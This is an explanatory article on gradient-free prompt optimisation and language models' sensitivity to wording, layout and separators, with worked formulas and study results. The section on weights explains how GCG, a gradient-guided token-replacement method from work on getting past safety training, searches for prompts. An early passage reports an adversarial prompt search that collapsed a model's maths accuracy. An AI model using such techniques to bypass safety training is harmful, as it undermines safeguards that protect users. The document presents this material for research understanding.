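# Gradient-free prompt search and language models' sensitivity to surface form

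## Prompts, target models and search without gradients

A prompt is the text that a language model receives: its standing instructions, any worked examples, and the question itself. Gradient-free prompt search is a family of automatic methods for finding prompts that change the behaviour of a language model, called the target model, usually to improve its performance on a task. A program tries many wordings, scores the target model's outputs under each, and keeps the wordings that score best, without using the model's internals, such as its gradients. Often a second language model, called the optimiser model, proposes the new wordings.

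In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search for prompt changes that would lower a model's score while leaving the task intact. The search found a few unrelated facts that, when added to the instructions for a set of competition mathematics problems, reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini from 76% to 10%.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The early Llama models, which are open models from Meta, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and many models have larger ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. This choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different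 answers.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and the full stop after it 0.9, the two-token answer has a probability of 0.72. Two measures often used in research on prompts are computed directly from this product.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/2 × 1/8) = 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for a jumble of word fragments, so it works as a rough automatic test of whether a prompt looks like natural language.

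The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, use it to compare two prompts by the outputs they bring about. They draw outputs $d_1, \dots, d_n$ from the model under prompt $p$ and work out how much less likely the same outputs would be under prompt $q$:

$$d_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(d_i \mid p) - \log P(d_i \mid q)\big]$$

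Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no", and answers "yes" 50% of the time under prompt A and 90% of the time under prompt B. The KL divergence from A to B is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. From B to A it is about 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. On long outputs the differences add up token by token, and the divergence can be well above 10. KL divergence compares the model's outputs under two prompts, so it doesn't measure whether a reader would think the prompts mean the same thing.

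The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set. Unlike fine-tuning, which changes the weights, prompt search changes only the input text, so it also works on commercial models whose owners keep the weights private.

A prompt usually comes in parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, and the user's message holds the current request. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, for example, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) put the task instructions in the system message and the current board position, with a list of legal moves, in the user's message. The optimiser can rewrite the instructions, add solved examples, or both, but it cannot change the board position.

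### The search problem

Let $M$ be the target model, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ a set of tasks, and $y_i$ whatever a scorer needs to mark the answer to task $x_i$, such as the correct solution. Let $s$ be a score between 0 and 1. The search looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(M(p, x_i),\, y_i\big) \qquad \text{using at most } B \text{ model calls}$$

The goal is to find the prompt with the highest average score within a fixed budget. The score can be anything a program can compute from an output. In the chess benchmark, a puzzle counts as solved only if the model gives the reference move at every position along the solution. Each position is a separate call, so one long puzzle can use up five calls.

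Published versions of the formula differ in how they define the best prompt. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, define it as the one with the highest score on a given evaluation set. Agrawal and colleagues define it as the one with the highest expected score over the whole distribution of tasks, including tasks that the search never tried. Practitioners nearly always want the prompt that is best over the whole distribution, but they can only compute scores on an evaluation set.

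Prompt searches have small budgets, which Agrawal and colleagues count in rollouts. A rollout is one full run of the system on a task plus the scoring of the result. Their searches on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task. Even 7,051 rollouts are only enough to test about 70 prompts on 100 questions each. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) uses a budget of 250.

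A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible prompts of five tokens, which make only a very short sentence. Scoring them all at a million per second would take some ten billion years, so practical methods look for a good prompt without proving that it is the best one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, describe the steps these methods share: start from one or more candidates, score them, use the results to produce new candidates, and stop when the budget runs out or the scores level off.

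Testing every prompt is possible if the vocabulary is small enough. With two symbols, there are only 62 strings of one to five tokens. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) uses neural networks that predict sequences of zeros and ones, and ranks every possible short prompt by the KL divergence between the behaviour it produces and the desired behaviour. Many prompts are almost as good as the best one. This result comes from a toy model and may not hold for real vocabularies, but if it does, a search has a fair chance of finding a good prompt but probably won't identify which of several good ones is best.

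### What the searcher can see

How a search can score candidate prompts depends on what the target model returns. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels. Black-box access means sending text and reading the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token log-probabilities. White-box access is full access, including weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Many authors also call access black-box when it includes token probabilities, as long as weights and gradients stay hidden.

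A search can use a model's text output alone to mark an answer right or wrong, run generated code against tests, or ask another language model for a written critique. Token probabilities allow finer scores. They show how likely the correct answer was even when the model did not give it, which is useful early on, when every candidate fails. They also reduce the number of model calls, because they give the likelihood of an exact answer directly, while detecting a one-in-a-thousand answer from text alone and estimating its frequency takes thousands of runs. Computing perplexity and KL divergence also requires token probabilities. Ramnath and colleagues point out that scores built on the full distribution of outputs use no gradients but are still unavailable for most black-box models.

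Companies have a reason to withhold token probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's architecture, a risk that Charnock and colleagues list. Some providers return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and the cut-off varies by provider (*Diff Mining*, 2026). Others return none. In September 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* marked the request field for token probabilities as "Ignored".

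The evidence for OpenAI and Google is weaker because it comes from users on the companies' forums. One thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities. In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got token probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. A third, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash do not return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. These posts may be out of date or mistaken about the cause, but anyone planning a search on a leading commercial model should probably expect it to return only text.

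### Why weights make the search easier

With white-box access, a search can use gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 in work on getting past safety training. Melamed and colleagues used it for a harmless purpose, to find prompts that reproduce the effect of an ordinary one. The search starts from a string of tokens and a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to the target. One backward pass estimates how the loss would change if any token in the vocabulary were placed at any position in the string. For a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that covers a million possible replacements. The estimates are rough, so GCG samples from the most promising replacements, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss and repeats the process.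 Someone who can only exchange text with the model can't compute these gradients. A gradient-free search has to run the model on each replacement to learn its effect, so testing all million would take a million scored prompts.

The names of some gradient-free methods can wrongly suggest that they compute gradients. Cui and colleagues describe ProTeGi, a 2023 method that refines prompts with "pseudo-gradients", and other authors write of textual gradients. In both cases the "gradient" is a language model's written comment on what went wrong and how the prompt might change. Like a gradient, the comment gives a direction for the change, but it doesn't come from differentiation, so these methods count as gradient-free.

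### Training, validation and held-out sets

A search that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to pick a prompt that was partly lucky. For example, if twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best score among them on a 24-question test will be about 86% on average. The extra 16 points are due to chance, so the chosen prompt should still average 70% on new questions.

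Researchers deal with this by splitting their tasks into training, validation and test sets. The optimiser writes new candidate prompts using the questions, the model's answers and the marks from the training set. Scores on the validation set determine which candidates are kept. The test set is held out from both steps, so only the score there is a fair estimate of how good the prompt is. Some studies don't separate the training and validation sets. The chess benchmark, for example, has 559 training puzzles and 559 test puzzles, and each optimiser has its own way of using the training puzzles to choose a prompt.

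Recent results show how much the precaution matters. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examines 17 edited prompts from a search. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation questions, which also supplied the feedback for the edits, but by 5.2 on held-out questions, so about a third of the apparent improvement did not carry over. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search using 24 validation tasks raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks, whose topics were not used in the search. This gain was also smaller than the one on the validation set, and the paper attributes the difference to selection from a small, noisily scored sample.

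Small sets can also hide real differences. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 held-out examples, they were 8.34 percentage points apart, or ten questions. A search with a budget of a few hundred calls has to use small samples, but they still help a little. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, the prompt chosen on a small slice of the validation data beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points on 40 questions that the search had not used.

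The model itself can also cause random variation in results. Lesort and colleagues ran the same prompt three times on the same 559 test puzzles. The standard deviation across runs was zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.49 percentage points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, so a gain of a point or two from a single run may be due to chance.

Held-out questions normally come from the same source as the training questions, so a prompt that does well on them may still do poorly elsewhere. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that do well on held-out questions but worse on harder variants or related tasks. Such prompts have often grown long during the search, as narrow instructions were added to fit particular training examples.

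## What it means for wording to matter apart from meaning

An optimised prompt, the one that scores best in a search, can outperform the others for two reasons. It may give the target model useful information, such as a rule for a tricky kind of question. Or the model may happen to perform better with the prompt's surface form (its words, order, punctuation and layout, as distinct from its meaning). The score alone can't distinguish between these reasons, so an experimenter has to vary the wording and the meaning separately.

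### Two tests

In the rewording test, the experimenter makes meaning-preserving edits to a prompt, which change its surface form but not what competent readers take it to ask. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the model's performance depends on surface form.

In the changed-meaning test, the experimenter replaces the instruction with one that asks for something else, but still marks the answers against the original task. The score should fall. If it doesn't, the content of the original instruction probably contributed little to the original score.

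Let $w_1, \dots, w_k$ be wordings of an instruction with meaning $m$, let $w'_1, \dots, w'_k$ be wordings of an instruction with a different meaning $m'$, and let $S(w)$ be the score under wording $w$. The spread within one meaning is the gap between its best and worst wording:

$$\text{Spread}(m) = \max_i S(w_i) - \min_i S(w_i)$$

The effect of meaning is the difference between the two averages:

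$$D(m, m') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S(w_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} S(w'_j)$$

Suppose an experimenter tries a correct instruction and a misleading one, each in three wordings, and gets these scores:

| Instruction | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 62 | 54 | 62 | 16 |
| Misleading | 66 | 60 | 54 | 60 | 12 |

The averages differ by 2 points, while rewording the correct instruction changes the score by up to 16. Someone who tried only one wording of each could conclude that the correct instruction is much better (70 against 54) or that the misleading one is (66 against 54). A search that never tried the wording that scores 70 would return a misleading instruction as its best prompt.

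The spread depends on the two most extreme scores, so it tends to grow as more wordings are tried, and many papers report the standard deviation instead. Chance also widens the spread. If each score in the example came from a separate set of 100 questions, chance alone would put about 8 points between the best and worst of three equally good wordings. With 1,000 questions each, the gap would be less than 3 points.

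A spread of zero can be misleading too, because two wordings may both score 62 by getting different questions right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, therefore measure one question at a time. They define the accessibility of a question $q$ as

$$A_q = \Pr_{f \sim D_q}\big[\,Y(f) = 1\,\big]$$

where $f$ is a wording drawn at random from the reasonable ways of asking $q$, and $Y(f) = 1$ means that the model gets it right. In practice they take the share of tested wordings that succeed, so a question answered correctly in five wordings out of eight has an accessibility of 0.625.

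Psychologists have long checked questionnaires for this problem. If two versions meant to measure the same trait give different results, the questionnaire lacks parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies this term to language models whose answers change with spacing, punctuation or option labels.

### The early experiments

Around 2021, many researchers assumed that written instructions help a model in the way they help a person. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, ran a version of the changed-meaning test. Their main task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They wrote more than 30 templates to go around the two texts:

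- Instructive templates asked whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.
- Misleading templates asked for something else, such as whether one text paraphrases the other or whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates put a stray sentence between the texts, for example one about boiling bonito flakes for stock.
- Null templates joined the two texts and added nothing.

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Given solved examples to learn from, models did as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Results for misleading templates varied by model. GPT-3's performance, given 16 examples, did not differ statistically significantly between instructive templates and any other kind except null ones.

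The most striking scores came from T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Given no examples and the template "Is that grammatically correct?", it reached 78% accuracy, the same as with a proper instruction. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have given the same answer every time and scored 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick also varied the answer words, and here meaning mattered a great deal. When "no" stood for "follows" and "yes" for "does not follow", ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower than with the normal labels. Surface form mattered too, since models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no".

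Null templates did far worse than the others, which suggests that the models did not simply ignore the templates. The results are harder to apply to prompt search, because most of the experiments with solved examples also trained the model's weights on those examples. A model can then learn the task from the labels, regardless of the template. The results without examples come closer to prompt search, which leaves the weights fixed. In those, T0++ did significantly better on average with instructive templates than with any other kind, although some misleading templates matched them.

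Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, raised a related doubt about continuous prompts. A continuous prompt is a series of vectors that gradient training adjusts and that the model receives in place of the vectors for ordinary words. To read one, researchers replace each vector with the word whose own vector is nearest. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts to do a task well and, at the same time, to read as a text $t$ of their choosing:

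$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma \cdot \text{dist}(p, t)$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the model's loss on the task, the distance measures how far the prompt is from the text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, on five classification tasks. The 62 chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On average, the prompts were about 1.5% less accurate than unrestricted ones, though most of them matched the unrelated text almost word for word. On a film-review task, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. Prompts that read as a true description of the task did no better than those that read as unrelated text.

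This result is limited evidence about ordinary prompts because the model received the trained vectors, not the vectors of the words nearest to them. Infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, so typing the unrelated text would give the model different input. The experiment shows that the nearest words are a poor guide to what a continuous prompt does. It doesn't show whether the unrelated text can do the task.

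Gradient-free search returns actual text, so the result doesn't have to be translated into words, but the text can still be odd. In *GRIPS*, Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022) edited instructions phrase by phrase and found that some edits raised accuracy even though they made the instruction incoherent. Meaning still mattered, since searches that began with an instruction written for the task ended with higher accuracy overall than searches that began with a generic one. Accuracy was low even after the search, when GPT-2 XL averaged 58.9%, slightly less than the 59.8% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

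### What later instruction-tuned models changed

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant and misleading instructions. Two years later, Webson, Loo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) by giving the templates to people. Each participant saw one test item, followed only by control items, so nobody could learn the task from practice. For the misleading templates, they chose texts for which following the instruction and doing the inference task required opposite answers.

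People mostly followed the misleading instructions. When told to judge whether two texts had the same meaning, they did so and scored 0 on inference. On the same prompt, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4's results were closer to people's than the other models' were, though they varied a lot between templates.

When a template contained an irrelevant sentence, people still did the inference task. With a complaint about Middle English inflections added, people scored 0.79 and the four models scored between 0.67 and 0.83. A steady score with an irrelevant sentence therefore isn't a sign of poor reading, because the sentence doesn't change what a sensible reader would do. The changed-meaning test needs an instruction to do something different. Adding an irrelevant sentence can also preserve the meaning of a prompt, so GPT-5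 Mini's collapse on competition mathematics when unrelated facts were added is an extreme failure of the rewording test.

Newer models still react to surface form. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and put the names in both orders. Swapping the names doesn't change the right answer, but Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in one position as in the other. Order affected all ten models, though the largest models' choices depended more on the figures they gave when asked for them. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reaches a similar view: instruction-tuned models depend less on carefully made examples, but they may still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available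 tools.

### Chance, answer format and missing information

A score can differ between two wordings even if surface form has no effect on how well the model does the task. The most obvious cause is the random choice of tokens. One way to measure it is to run the same prompt several times and compare the variation with the variation between wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this with two standard deviations for each model and question:

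$$\sigma_{\text{seed}} = \text{std}\big(\{r_s\}_{s=1}^{10}\big) \qquad \sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \text{std}\big(\{r_v\}_{v=1}^{30}\big)$$

The first covers ten responses to one prompt under different random seeds. The second covers responses to 30 variants of the prompt at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token.

Faghih and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the same random sampling within and between wordings. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) answered questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same, so the effect of wording is real. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%, which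 means that more than a third of the disagreement between wordings would have occurred without any rewording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, where it got only about 1% right and correctness could hardly vary. The comparison doesn't cover the leading models of 2026.

Studies that run each wording once can't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs, so *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of the prompt's share of the variation as an upper bound. The random variation can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt accounted for 34% of the variation in how many ideas the models produced, while the choice of prompt accounted for 4%.

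A model that answers one prompt consistently may still answer a paraphrase of it differently. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked 20 genes from the same data under two similar prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list on every run of one prompt but a very different list for the other.

Rigid scoring is another source of false differences. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. They first used rigid scoring methods, which searched for an answer in an expected form or compared the probabilities of the answer options. They also had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 0.28 with rigid scoring and 0.005 with the judge, because the templates had changed the form of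 the answers far more than their correctness.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring, but some remained when human annotators marked a sample of the answers. On 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy can still stay almost constant, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. An answer in the wrong format is also a practical failure if a program has to read it, even if a person would accept it.

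Finally, a new wording may supply information that the old one left out. Replacing "Review: … Sentiment:" with "Classify this review as positive or negative" changes the meaning, because only the second prompt states which answers are allowed. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten fuller instructions on each of three tasks. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.6% accuracy with the minimal prompts (standard deviation 14.4 points) and 57.0% with the fuller ones (standard deviation 0.6 points).

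Fuller instructions did not always help. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on film reviews, they lowered the average from 82.6% to 77.6% and more than doubled the standard deviation. Missing information explains much of the variation in some settings and none in others. It probably matters because models, as *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found, can often guess requirements that a prompt leaves out but do so inconsistently.

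*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) offers a useful checklist of what to keep the same across all versions of a prompt in a rewording test: the task or marking criteria, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

### Four hard cases

Adding "Think step by step" to a prompt changes its meaning, because a person who followed the instruction would work through the intermediate steps. Replacing that phrase with "work through the problem one step at a time" would change the wording but preserve the meaning.

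Recent evidence from coding models fits this reading. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports a preregistered benchmark of six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5. Instructions to think deeply made the models reason 1.6 to 2.2 times as much. Repeating the task word for word had almost no effect on cost, so prompt length doesn't explain the increase.

The same benchmark shows a weakness in the changed-meaning test, which is that success rates alone could hide a model's response to an instruction. An instruction to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied the amount of reasoning by 2.4 to 7.4 on the open models, but the success rate hardly changed (96.5% without the instruction and 95.2% with it). A steady score is evidence that a model ignored a new instruction only if following the instruction would have lowered the score, as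 with Webson and Pavlick's question about grammar.

Politeness is usually surface form. Adding "please" to an arithmetic problem doesn't change the task, but in a request to draft a letter it may hint at the tone the writer wants. Experiments often mix politeness with other changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares two prompts for models that grade answers, one beginning "You are an impartial judge" and the other "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". The majority verdict differed between the prompts on several of the ten questions sampled. But the polite prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so the difference can't be attributed to politeness.

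Replacing one delimiter with another, such as the colon after the word "Question" with a dash, is almost purely a change of surface form. The exceptions are prompts in which the character carries content, as in program code or a data table, or marks where a quoted passage ends.

Whether a role description changes a prompt's meaning depends largely on the task. "You are a doctor" may call for technical terms in a medical explanation, but it adds nothing to a multiplication problem. In a survey of cultural values, "You are from Japan" changes the question. In grading prompts, the role seems to matter little. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) codes 50 such prompts for six features, including role, sentence structure, length and choice of verb. None was linked to agreement between models more strongly than chance would predict. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because models can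 agree on a wrong grade.

### The objection that no two wordings mean the same

A critic can reject the rewording test altogether by arguing that no two wordings mean exactly the same thing. Any change in the score might then reflect a small change in meaning.

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, traces this worry to the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who pointed out that two descriptions can refer to the same thing in different ways. In one of Wahle's everyday examples, "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" are close to equivalent in many conversations, but a person who dislikes chihuahuas may be fond of dogs in general.

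One can reply that the test doesn't need exact synonyms, only wordings that a reader would act on in the same way. Faghih and colleagues give the pair "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" Anyone who understands both would give the same answer, though a philosopher may find a difference between them. On this view, equivalence depends on the task, so "dog" can safely replace "chihuahua" in one prompt but not in another.

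The critic might answer that the model is responding to a shade of meaning that readers overlook. That would mostly change what we call the finding, because the score would still depend on something that the people who write and read the prompt don't act on. A 16-point gap would also be a very large effect for a shade of meaning.

Checking equivalence in practice is harder. Faghih and colleagues had language models screen their rewordings, and human annotators agreed with the screening on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Even so, if 2.5% of the accepted rewordings changed the meaning, a question with eight rewordings would have an 18% chance of including at least one that did. Such errors hardly affect an average score, but they can make a model look unreliable when it has to succeed on every wording.

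People can also judge two prompts equivalent and still act differently on them. The experiment by Webson and colleagues is a stronger check because it recorded what people did with each prompt. Checking behavior matters most for tasks without a single right answer. The two gene-ranking prompts in *When Stability Fails* differed slightly in emphasis, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have responded to that difference. Two biologists might also have returned different lists, and without knowing how different, it is hard to say how much of the models' disagreement came from surface form.

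## How much formatting and paraphrase change measured results

When researchers change only the layout or phrasing of a prompt, they find spreads (gaps between the best and worst scores) from one or two percentage points to more than 80. The spread depends on the model and the task, but also on how many prompts the researchers try and how they score the answers.

### FormatSpread

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of layout alone. Their tool, FormatSpread, generates many layouts of the same prompt and estimates the best and worst scores among them without testing every layout in full.

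The layouts come from a grammar, a set of rules for building them. A prompt for a reading task might have one field that starts "Passage: " and another that starts "Answer: ". Each field has a descriptor (the word "Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separator, the capitalisation of the descriptor, the characters between fields and, in multiple-choice questions, the option labels (for example, from letters to Roman numerals). It can't replace a descriptor with a synonym, so "PASSAGE - " counts as equivalent to "Passage: " but "Text: " does not. Extra rules exclude layouts that people would be unlikely to write.

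Testing 320 layouts on 2,500 questions each would take 800,000 model calls. To save calls, FormatSpread treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and wants to find the one that pays best without wasting many coins on the others. Here each layout is a machine, each question is a coin and a correct answer is a payout. The method, Thompson sampling, works as follows:

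1. For each layout, count the correct answers $S$ among the $N$ questions tried so far. Represent its unknown accuracy by the probability distribution $\text{Beta}(\alpha + S,\ \beta + N - S)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express a starting guess.
2. Draw a random value from each layout's distribution and choose the layout with the highest value.
3. Try that layout on a small batch of new questions, update its counts and return to step 2.
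4. When half the budget is gone, search for the worst layout in the same way, choosing the lowest value each time and keeping all the earlier results.

With a neutral starting guess ($\alpha = \beta = 1$), the distribution for a layout with 15 correct answers out of 20 has a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with about 3 points for 150 out of 200. A layout with few trials can therefore still get a high draw and be tested again, while a clearly poor one soon stops being tested. With 51,200 calls for 320 layouts, the estimated spread was within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when every layout got the same number of questions.

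Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, far below the 76-point spread for Llama 2 13B that later papers often quote. With 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2 points, respectively.

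In one task, Llama 2 7B had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model's errors with the colons were systematic.

Layout could also change which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other model led by at least 2 points under a second layout.

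Many prompt searches improve a prompt through a series of small edits, which works best if small edits have small, consistent effects. Sclar and colleagues took sequences of three layouts, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy steadily rose or fell. This happened in about 33% of cases, as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. They conclude that step-by-step search may work poorly for layout. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because they scored each layout on only 250 questions, and sampling error also scrambles the order of close scores.

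### Two older studies of paraphrase

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing an instruction changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The study covered more than 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that a developer who wants to know how robust a model is average over many prompts, and that a team choosing a model for one product compare each model's best prompt.

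Sadrieh also cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, who found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. The model scored 9.38% with the worst prompt. Within the Llama 2 chat family, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B model.

### One character between examples

Many benchmark prompts contain solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between those examples, trying 30 options such as a newline, a comma and a hash sign. They used three multiple-choice tests, MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. The table gives the spreads in percentage points.

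| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

A single separator character accounts for some of the largest gaps. Gemma scored 65% on CommonsenseQA when a question mark separated the examples, and between 79% and 81.4% with every other character. GPT-4o's scores on MMLU had a spread of 45.6 points, but 28 of the 30 lay between 61% and 78.6%, with only the question mark (33%) and the colon (48.9%) falling below that range. The separator comes right after an example's answer, so a question mark there could suggest doubt about the answer, and the edit may change more than surface form.

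Su and colleagues also report that changing this character can put any model first, but this seems to require giving different models different characters. When the three small models all use the same character, Qwen scores highest on MMLU with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma with the other five, and Llama with none.

Adding a line that names the separator raised average scores, in one case from 29.9% to 57.8% (Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA). Su and colleagues describe this as a gain in robustness, but the spread in scores grew in four of the nine combinations of model and test they tried, including from 29 to 46 points for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA.

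### Long lists of rules, long documents and medical questions

Short multiple-choice questions don't resemble most of what people ask a model to do. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) tested longer prompts on five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models. Eliav presented the same content in four layouts: markdown with headings and bullet points, plain text, prose and tables.

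The first experiment gave the models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as word limits and forbidden words, and a program checked whether the answer obeyed them. With 80 rules or more, no model followed all of them in any layout. At 160 rules, the position of the rules (in the system prompt or the user's message) mattered at least as much as their layout for four of the five models. Putting them in the system prompt helped some models and hurt others.

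In the second experiment, the models answered questions about a text of up to 512,000 tokens that described invented places, guilds and creatures. Recall was close to perfect in every layout up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell sharply. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst layout. The best layout for one model and length was the worst for another. Some of the effect may come from length, because layout added 22% to 37% to the plain-text token count, and accuracy fell as each model approached the limit of what it could handle.

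Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested several medical models and older general models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on edited multiple-choice medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset. Some edits replaced medical terms with synonyms, and others changed the order or structure of sentences. The models mostly handled simple substitutions but often failed when the sentence structure changed.

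One example shows two kinds of failure. The prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and asked for a diagnosis in a fixed data format. With the original wording, the model correctly answered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With different vocabulary, it gave the same diagnosis but used the wrong labels in the data format. With a different sentence structure, it wrongly answered pulmonary oedema. A rigid scorer could mark both later answers wrong, although only the last contains a medical error.

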